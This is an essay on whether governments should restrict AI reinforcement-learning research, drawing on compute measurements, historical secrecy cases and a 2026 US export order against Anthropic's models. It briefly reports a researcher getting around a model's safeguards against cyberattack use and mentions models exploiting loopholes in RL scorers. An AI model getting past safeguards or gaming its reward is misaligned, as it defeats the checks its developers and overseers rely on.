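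The researchers trained small models with up to 29 million parameters, adding or removing one improvement at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes, including the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. The gain from later changes to the transformer stayed about the same at every model size they tested.

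The switch to the transformer was different, because its value grew with scale. The older network needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute that developers of notable models used in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they counted added a combined factor of only 2.6.

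Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The transformer and the better division of compute account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up factors that multiply. Gundlach and colleagues infer that new algorithms have helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones, and that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

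Barnett's finding is compatible with this, because he measured the computing power needed to invent a method, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how much developers gain from using it. Eight old chips were enough to invent the transformer, but a developer limited to eight old chips would have gained much less from it than one with thousands. Such a developer might also overlook a valuable idea, because improvements that grow with scale can look minor in small experiments, and some might even look harmful.

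The estimate of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale measurements because it depends on extending a curve from tiny models to models that used many thousands of times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small changes in the curve's slope would alter the result. Better tuning of the older networks might also have narrowed the gap. Like Barnett, Gundlach and colleagues left RL out.

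The closest evidence for RL is the ScaleRL study, in which some settings looked worse in short runs but better in long ones. But the ideas in DAPO were useful to anyone with a mid-sized model, and some of them follow from the formula alone. RL therefore probably has some improvements that depend on scale and some that don't, but nobody has yet measured the proportions as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

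### Why RL spends most of its time writing

RL also uses chips differently from pretraining. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens at once. In RL, the model must first write the text, and each token depends on the ones before it. Each update changes the model, so it must then write new attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this repeated writing as work that pretraining does not require.

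Generating text is slow mainly because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 64 gigabytes of weights. An H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 13 milliseconds. At that rate, an attempt of 16,000 tokens takes at least 213 seconds on one chip, however fast the chip can calculate. Developers make better use of each pass by generating many attempts at once on the same chip.

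The measured share of training spent writing attempts varies with their length. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), writing took at least half the time when training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four older chips. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that writing used 70% of computing resources for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model at that length, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or longer. These figures come from particular systems, and better software can lower them. In one step measured in *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish its attempts sat idle for about 76% of the writing time, waiting for the longest ones.

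A control based on processing speed therefore fits RL poorly. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, is 20% faster than the H100 at running models, even though American rules at the time allowed the H20 and banned the H100. IFP was urging the government to block the H20, but its claim fits the arithmetic above, in which memory speed determines how fast a model runs. The 2026 licences for the H200 did limit memory speed, to 6,500 gigabytes a second. The threshold for rented chips has no such limit, so an H100 and an H200 count the same, even though the H200's extra memory makes it better at generating attempts.

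### A developer with the papers but few chips

A developer that has read every RL paper but owns few chips can save some compute by changing how it trains models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares training with 5 and 64 attempts per task on school-level math problems. The model learned more from each task with 64 attempts, but it reached similar final performance with 5, using a fraction of the compute.

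A developer short of chips can save compute by having the model make fewer attempts at each task, but it then needs a larger supply of tasks, which is the part of RL that is hardest to copy from papers. With GRPO, a model learns from a task only if its attempts include at least one success and one failure. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, 5 attempts have about a 23% chance of including both, so the developer needs an average of 22 attempts for each useful task. With 64 attempts, the chance is 96%, but the average rises to 66 attempts. The smaller groups use more than four times as many tasks for each useful one, and they give a rougher estimate of each attempt's value.

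A company could also have its model write attempts on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for the updates. Writing attempts is similar to ordinary use of a finished model, which domestic Chinese chips can probably handle better than long training runs. But the rounding errors that Khatri and colleagues found between two kinds of software would probably be worse between two makes of chip, and the company would have to solve that problem first.

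Short training runs provide much of the benefit of longer ones. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, the early part of training produced a disproportionate share of the total improvement. But a developer with few chips would struggle to tell which methods keep improving with more compute, and would test fewer ideas. With a tenth of a competitor's chips, it would need at least a hundred days to repeat the competitor's ten-day run, or would have to settle for a smaller one.

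Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would mainly affect the pretraining of flagship models, while measures against distillation would affect post-training sooner. That is plausible for companies that do much of their post-training on other models' outputs. A company that had to replace those outputs with its own RL would need more chips for post-training, so the two restrictions together could delay it more than either would alone. The chip shortage will probably get worse as developers train models on longer tasks, such as operating a computer, which *SortedRL* predicts will increase the share of training time spent generating outputs.

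Chip controls can also lead people with the knowledge to move. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that China's best engineers might change jobs or leave the country if they can't get chips. If they joined American companies, they would bring their tacit knowledge, so the controls would delay China but help advance the frontier. A deemed-export rule on RL would limit that help, because the companies would need a licence before sharing their training methods with many of the new arrivals.

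## What happened when governments restricted other sciences?

No government has yet classified RL research or barred its publication, so evidence about the effects of such a rule comes from other fields. Physicists and governments tried to keep nuclear research secret, and American intelligence officials tried to restrict academic work on cryptography. Economists have also measured the effects on inventors and scientists when the two world wars cut them off from each other's work. The useful questions in each case are what people withheld, from whom, what the excluded side did instead, and how much time it lost.

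### The graphite measurement

Scientists, not officials, made the first attempt at secrecy about nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in America and France to stop publishing on the subject because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting in April that each fission releases several neutrons, which meant a chain reaction might be possible. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg alerted the German military.

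From February 1940, physicists in America withheld several important papers. The most important was probably one reporting a measurement on graphite, according to a history of classification by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Mark and Scher quote. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, but doesn't absorb too many of them. The measurement showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator.

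German scientists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer and gave up on graphite. The error probably came from boron contamination in their sample. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms are enough to double the absorption. If the Germans had seen the American figure, they would have had reason to suspect their own sample.

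German physicists used heavy water instead of graphite. Most of it came from one plant in occupied Norway, and Allied sabotage and bombing kept them short of it. The first American graphite reactor ran in December 1942. The German project still had no self-sustaining reaction when the war in Europe ended more than two years later.

Secrecy can explain only part of that gap. Quist claims only that German efforts "might have been significantly different" if the Germans had known the American result. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon traced the error to impurities, and army officials preferred heavy water partly because very pure graphite looked expensive. Germany also gave its project far less money and staff than the United States gave its own. Withholding the paper may have delayed the German project, but nobody can say by how much.

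A developer could make a similar mistake in RL. The rounding error that Khatri and colleagues describe limited the performance that an otherwise good recipe could reach, so a company that didn't know about the error might reject the recipe. But the company could repeat the test within days or weeks. It might well also read about the fix in another developer's paper, whereas the Germans had no third country still publishing on reactors.

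### Soviet espionage

Once the American government took over fission research, it tried to keep bomb designs and production methods from Germany, its Soviet ally and most of its own citizens. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, took this as a clue that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

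The Soviet Union got much of the missing information from spies, who made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on several historians. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a September 1944 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, mentions a new batch of about 3,000 pages from spies. A physicist who joined the Soviet intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

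Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not American disinformation, and on 29 August 1949 they tested a copy of the bomb. Days after Hiroshima, the American government had also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, which Soviet engineers used as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for new staff.

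The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, espionage saved two to three years, and perfect secrecy about the design would have extended the American monopoly from about four years to only six or seven, because Soviet physicists were good enough to do the work themselves. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's estimate a subjective guess but a plausible one, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

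The leak also weakened a control on materials. The Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made it slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to separate enough uranium-235 for the simplest type of bomb. The poorer ore was good enough for producing plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb. In AI, a training method that needs less compute could weaken chip controls in the same way. GRPO did this on a small scale by dropping the second network.

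### Skills that the documents left out

Soviet engineers still had to do the practical work of building nuclear weapons, even with 10,000 stolen pages. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to this work. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they write, a country that resumed later would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent rather than just copy it.

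Their evidence is the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. They write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

The dates of the early programmes fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The United States took about three years from the start of its full-scale effort to its first test. The Soviet Union took four with the stolen design, and Britain took more than five after deciding to build a bomb in 1947, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But both countries were poorer and had been damaged by war, so missing skills are only one possible reason they were slower. The argument is an interpretation of history,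 with no control group and no estimate of the delay in months. Weapons designers also have an interest in stressing skills that only they possess.

In the 1960s, America's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. By 1967 they had produced a credible design for an implosion bomb. The experiment shows that outsiders can design a weapon, but not that they can manufacture one, because the physicists never had to make the plutonium or build the device.

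In RL, too, a formula isn't enough to build a working system, but engineers can work out the rest much faster than bomb-makers can, as Yu and colleagues did with the details missing from the R1 paper. A bomb-maker can't test a complete bomb until a factory has spent years producing plutonium.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, agencies such as the American National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, did most advanced research on codes. That began to change in November 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. In 1977, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which lets anyone lock a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key unlock it.

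A toy version of RSA shows how little information a reader needs. Multiply two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To send the number 4, raise it to the power 3 and keep the remainder after division by 33:

$$4^3 = 64 \equiv 31 \pmod{33}, \qquad 31^7 \equiv 4 \pmod{33}$$

The sender transmits 31, and the receiver raises it to the power 7 to recover the 4. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, so outsiders can't work out the private exponent. A competent programmer could build a working system from the published description.

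NSA officials worried that foreign governments would adopt codes that the agency could not break. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might violate the arms-export rules. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself to protect them from legal trouble. In 1978 the government imposed patent secrecy orders on a Wisconsin computer scientist's encryption device and on a voice scrambler invented in Seattle, then lifted both within months, after protests.

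The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group it had helped set up recommended voluntary review. Researchers could send the agency their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Academics kept publishing, and an annual conference on the subject began the same year. The pressure delayed a few papers by a few months and probably discouraged some people from working in the field, but it did not keep the central methods from anyone.

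GCHQ's work on public-key encryption better shows how long real secrecy can last. James Ellis of GCHQ proposed the general idea in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a method like Diffie and Hellman's soon afterwards. GCHQ told its American partners but kept the work secret from everyone else until 1997.

Outsiders discovered the same methods independently. Cocks was about three and a half years ahead of the MIT group, and Williamson was nearly three years ahead of Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ kept its work secret for another two decades, even though the methods had already been published. It gained little from its lead, because it made hardly any practical use of the methods at the time, and academics and companies developed the applications.

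Restrictions on encryption products lasted longer than the pressure on encryption research. Until the late 1990s, American companies often had to sell weaker encryption abroad than at home. That slowed the spread of secure software to ordinary users, even though researchers around the world already knew how to make stronger encryption.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

American patent records give better evidence of what would have happened without secrecy than these histories, which each have only one outcome. The records cover thousands of inventions, only some of which officials kept secret. In July 1940, Congress renewed the Patent Office's power to impose secrecy, and a year later it added a penalty of up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one patent application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly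 all of them on 30 November 1945.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. Because officials chose important inventions to keep secret, simply comparing secret and open patents would mislead. Gross used differences in how long inventions stayed secret, which was typically years for those filed in 1940 and only months for those filed in 1945. He compared the secret patents from each year with open patents of the same year and technical class. As a further check, he looked at about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy and left open.

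Long secrecy reduced later work that built on an invention. Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, relative to open patents. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up work, after which inventors took up the ideas again. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could sometimes get permission to share secret inventions with one another.

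Secrecy also drove companies out of some fields. Gross's estimates imply that a company whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with almost no secret applications, after allowing for their pre-war records. The effect was 67 points for companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents and 22 points for those with 20 or more, though the 22-point figure could be due to chance. Companies remained less likely to patent in the affected fields until at least 1960.

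Gross also found signs that the orders worked. New technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents jumped in use in books and other patents only in 1945. This shows that the information stayed out of print, but not whether spies obtained it, and spies were copying atomic secrets in the same years. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his main analysis.

The main weakness is that patents are only a rough record of invention. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents, although Gross thinks large companies would have reacted more strongly than small ones if that were the case. The citation records begin only in 1947, so they miss some early follow-up work. Gross also could not measure the effect on the whole economy. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

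The most relevant result for RL is that small companies without government contracts often left the field, while large companies with such contracts could continue. A secrecy rule that exempted cleared contractors might likewise delay start-ups and universities much more than frontier developers.

### Scientists cut off from foreign journals after 1914

The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used date stamps in Harvard's library to show how much the split delayed journals. Before the war, one German chemistry journal arrived 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took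 about 100. The share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from their own country.

To find out whether this slowed research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for instance, had relied heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists.

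After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the biologists'. At that rate, a field would need one and a half times as long to produce the same number of papers, though paper counts are a crude measure of progress. Losing access to the top 1% of research had about twice the effect of losing access to the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost far more output than the others, which suggests that a break in communication can slow the most advanced research.

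War could have caused some of this by taking away students and money. The results held up when Iaria and colleagues allowed for war deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seemed to publish less, though that drop was not statistically clear. On the main measure, a difference this large between them and scientists who relied on enemy research would appear about 14% of the time even if both groups had lost equally. Broader definitions of leading research lowered that chance to about 1% in the strictest test. So the study is good evidence that isolation from foreign research reduces scientists' output, but weaker evidence that the split between the camps caused the whole decline.

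The study also measured losses on both sides. If only the United States banned RL publications, American researchers could still read Chinese papers, so they would be better placed than the biochemists of 1917. If both countries banned them, the situation would be closer to the one after 1914, and whichever country depended more on the other's best work would probably lose more.

### Which case is most like reinforcement learning?

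The chances of keeping a science secret depend a good deal on how many people already know it, whether using it requires rare materials, whether customers want it, and whether capable rivals publish.

| Case | Who already knew | Rare materials | Commercial demand | Open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite result, 1940 | A few physicists | Uranium and very pure graphite | Almost none | Almost none |
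| Bomb design, 1945 | Selected project staff and several spies | Uranium-235 or plutonium | None | None |
| Public-key cryptography, late 1970s | Anyone who read the papers | None | Growing, especially from banks | Universities in several countries |
| Wartime patents | Inventors, employers and officials | Varied | Strong in rubber, radio and chemicals | Few during the war |
| Science after 1914 | Most specialists, up to the outbreak of war | Few | Strong in chemistry | Neutral countries |
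| RL in 2026 | Researchers and engineers worldwide | Large numbers of advanced chips | Very strong | Chinese companies and universities in many countries |

Published RL methods most resemble academic cryptography. In both fields, the central ideas were published before anyone seriously tried to restrict them, private customers wanted the products, and researchers outside the government could make further discoveries. When Szilard tried to keep fission results secret in 1939, he could try to contact nearly every physicist who mattered, and one refusal was still enough to defeat the effort. Nobody could now identify every researcher who matters in RL.

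Unpublished training recipes are closer to the methods GCHQ kept secret, because outsiders know what the product does but not exactly how its makers built it. GCHQ's lead lasted about three years, when few people were working on the problem and none could see a finished product. OpenAI had far more competitors, all of whom could see what o1 did, and its lead in mathematics lasted less than five months.

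*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who suggests that secrecy might make sense for a science only if others are unlikely to discover the information independently, its potential harms are large compared with its benefits, and the government can control it effectively. Published RL fails the first and third conditions. The government might be able to control a company's private recipe for a while, but the near-simultaneous results from DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that others would often discover it independently. Whether RL's potential harms are large compared with its benefits depends on how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be.

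RL differs from cryptography in two important ways. A large RL run needs thousands of scarce chips, whereas RSA needs only an ordinary computer. RL papers also leave out much of what a developer needs, while a programmer can turn the RSA paper into working software. In these respects RL is more like the Soviet bomb project, where scarce ore and practical engineering slowed a country that already had the design. Unlike that project, though, RL relies on chips and environments that have many other uses, and customers pay for the results long before anyone reaches the final goal.

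## What does national-security framing do to research teams?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, whether customer or employee, could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted only 18 days and covered finished models rather than training methods, but it gives some idea of what happens when a government suddenly closes part of a frontier developer's work to foreign researchers.

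### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

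On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. The letter making this change also exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions on both models. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had by then blocked most uses of the technique that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had also offered the government more early access to future models.

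*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers the Commerce Department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

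Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Entry 4E091, which it was not enforcing, covered only weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. It had also never used a regulation about the intelligence services of particular countries to require licences for all foreigners worldwide.

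Some of these objections would be weaker against an order on RL know-how. A company that shows a training recipe to a foreign engineer does transfer technology. If the government is allowed to impose a licence requirement by letter, it could restrict a recipe quickly, without adding it to the control list. It would still have trouble justifying a worldwide licence requirement.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion is an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have had to decide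 whether they were lawful.

### Why did the government act?

In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The most common explanation is that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

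*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two competing accounts. A security researcher who had seen the Amazon work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. A single-source report said officials were also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company.

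The order was meant to delay a rival if officials feared distillation, or to prevent misuse by anyone if they feared the jailbreak. Neither concern involves wrongdoing by Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost access because the department used a law that treats people differently by nationality.

Hoefer also distinguishes two tests: a government could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The second test is much easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it would cover nearly every frontier model. Officials writing an RL rule would face the same choice. The first test would exempt GRPO because it is already public, while the second might not.

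### How much research time did Anthropic lose?

The public record shows that the order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, and that the dispute took up senior people's time. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend to argue against the order, and that technical staff met Commerce officials again on the Monday. There are no published figures for postponed experiments or lost working hours, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the order slowed its research.

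A simple calculation gives the likely scale. Suppose half of a research team is foreign, and that each of those researchers works 25% more slowly without the newest model:

$$14 \text{ days} \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 1.75 \text{ days}$$

The team would lose less than two days, or seven if the foreign researchers could do no useful work. The true figure was probably nearer the lower end, because Anthropic's older models remained available as coding assistants. If the order had lasted a year, the same assumptions would give a loss of 46 to 183 days, although a company would have time to reassign people.

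An order that covered models still in training would affect RL teams more severely. An engineer who designs a scorer has to read the model's attempts to see whether it is learning the task or exploiting a loophole. Without permission to use the model, that engineer couldn't do the job, whereas a colleague who uses the model only to write code could switch to another one.

Delaying a product is also different from delaying research. Anthropic claimed that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". HSF Kramer cites press reports that, later in June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A developer that has to stage a release earns less from the model and learns less from its users, but its researchers can keep training the next one.

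The possibility of another order may have longer-lasting effects than the order itself. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return and harm its reputation with customers, partners and employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to list such risks when they sell shares, so the warning doesn't show that any employee left because of the order.

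### Foreign researchers at American laboratories

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that, in July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites this estimate in arguing against excluding foreign staff. A rule on foreign persons would affect a smaller share, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad.

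AI companies don't publish such figures for their own staff, but when Meta announced a new laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

Most computer science doctorates from American universities go to people born abroad, according to Oschinski (2025). An employer that hired only citizens would have to choose from a minority of new graduates and compete for them with every other employer under the same rule.

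Many Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States despite years of political tension. Metz and Tan describe a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still doing research at American universities or companies, a loss of about 2% a year. But the study followed people who already had careers in the country, so it doesn't measure how many students decided not to come. Chinese researchers told Metz and Tan that visas had become harder to get and that they were afraid to travel in case officials refused to let them back in.

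A company's own statements about security can also drive people away. The Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he wrote. Because he went to another frontier developer in the United States, his move probably did little to slow frontier AI progress overall. If a government rule had applied to both companies, moving to Google would not have let him avoid it.

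### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

The technology news site The Information reported, according to Just Security, that American officials had discussed going further than the June order by barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. Just Security notes that the memorandum mentioned help with vetting employees. The letter to Anthropic, issued about a week later, ordered the company to shut out its foreign staff rather than offering to help vet them.

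Worries about spying have some basis. A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room.

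A nationality rule would not have stopped all of these people. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but the deemed-export rules treat him like an American because he is a permanent resident of the United States. The hacker did not need a job at OpenAI to gain access.

Demands for tighter rules have continued. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" China already had spies in both. He offered no evidence that outsiders could check. He wants compulsory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace. In November, the advocacy group Humans First also called for more scrutiny of foreign employees at AI companies.

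Just Security recommends vetting people according to what they can access. Defence contractors and chipmakers already do this through technology control plans, which specify who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Under such a plan, an AI laboratory would only need to check most employees' immigration status and whether they appear on government watchlists. People who use unreleased models would answer questions about their foreign travel, contacts and finances. The few who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards would face much deeper checks, repeated throughout their employment. Many RL engineers would be in the middle group because they work with models before release.

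Vetting also causes delays. A company needs a separate licence for each Chinese national whose job involves controlled technology, and the employee can't do that work while the application is pending. Exceptions are available to nationals of many partner countries but not to Chinese nationals, even though China is the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers.

California law requires an employer that buys an investigative report on an employee to disclose what the inquiry covers and offer the employee a copy of the results. A counter-espionage specialist told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the person under suspicion would see the findings. If the government did the vetting, it could keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. That would make vetting faster, but rejected employees might never learn why they were rejected.

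### The China Initiative and China's travel limits

The best evidence on how suspicion affects scientists comes from university research before the AI boom. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding ties to Chinese institutions, and several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the campaign in February 2022. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, began its own investigations in 2018. The South China Morning Post reported that some Chinese-American professors lost their posts over undisclosed ties and that some Chinese scholars lost long-term visas without explanation.

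Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, tracked the output of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when papers were weighted by their impact. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had more American-Chinese collaboration.

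Most of these scientists were never investigated, so the study suggests that the campaign affected many people whom officials never contacted. The pandemic complicates the comparison because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, which could have hurt collaboration with China more than other partnerships. Medical research also differs from AI, where much of the leading work takes place in companies that don't depend on federal grants.

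Fear may be one reason for such a decline. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 42% said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many who had thought about leaving may not do so.

The China Initiative also hurt Chinese scientists' work. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, found that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers with past American collaborators fell after the campaign began. The decline was largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. The affected researchers moved away from American co-authors and towards more basic research. The campaign may therefore have slowed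 research in both countries, and neither study measures which lost more. Chinese groups now publish many of the leading RL methods, so American AI researchers probably have more to lose from a break in collaboration than they did in 2018.

Metz and Tan cite an analysis by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers, which found that American and Chinese researchers have co-written AI research more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft alone co-authored at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations.

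The Chinese government has begun to restrict its own researchers' travel. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. There was no formal ban, but those who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards.

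These limits mainly affect the sharing of tacit knowledge, because a researcher who can't attend a conference in California can still post a paper online. They make it harder for American companies to recruit the engineers who built China's best models, and for those engineers to learn from informal conversations with American colleagues. Nobody has measured how much either side has lost.

### How security status can speed up a laboratory

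So far the security framing has only taken time and people away from teams, but it can also bring them money, customers and political protection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis for the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the process as securitisation, in which officials recast an issue as an existential threat, which then justifies exceptional measures and leaves the decisions to a smaller group. A company inside that group may benefit. RUSI argues that giving the government early access to models can hinder competitors and help a company win public contracts.

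Direct government payments have been modest by industry standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic reportedly considered spending five times that maximum on RL environments in a single year. Access to government computing, faster permits for data centres or exemption from a rule that binds competitors could be worth much more than the contracts.

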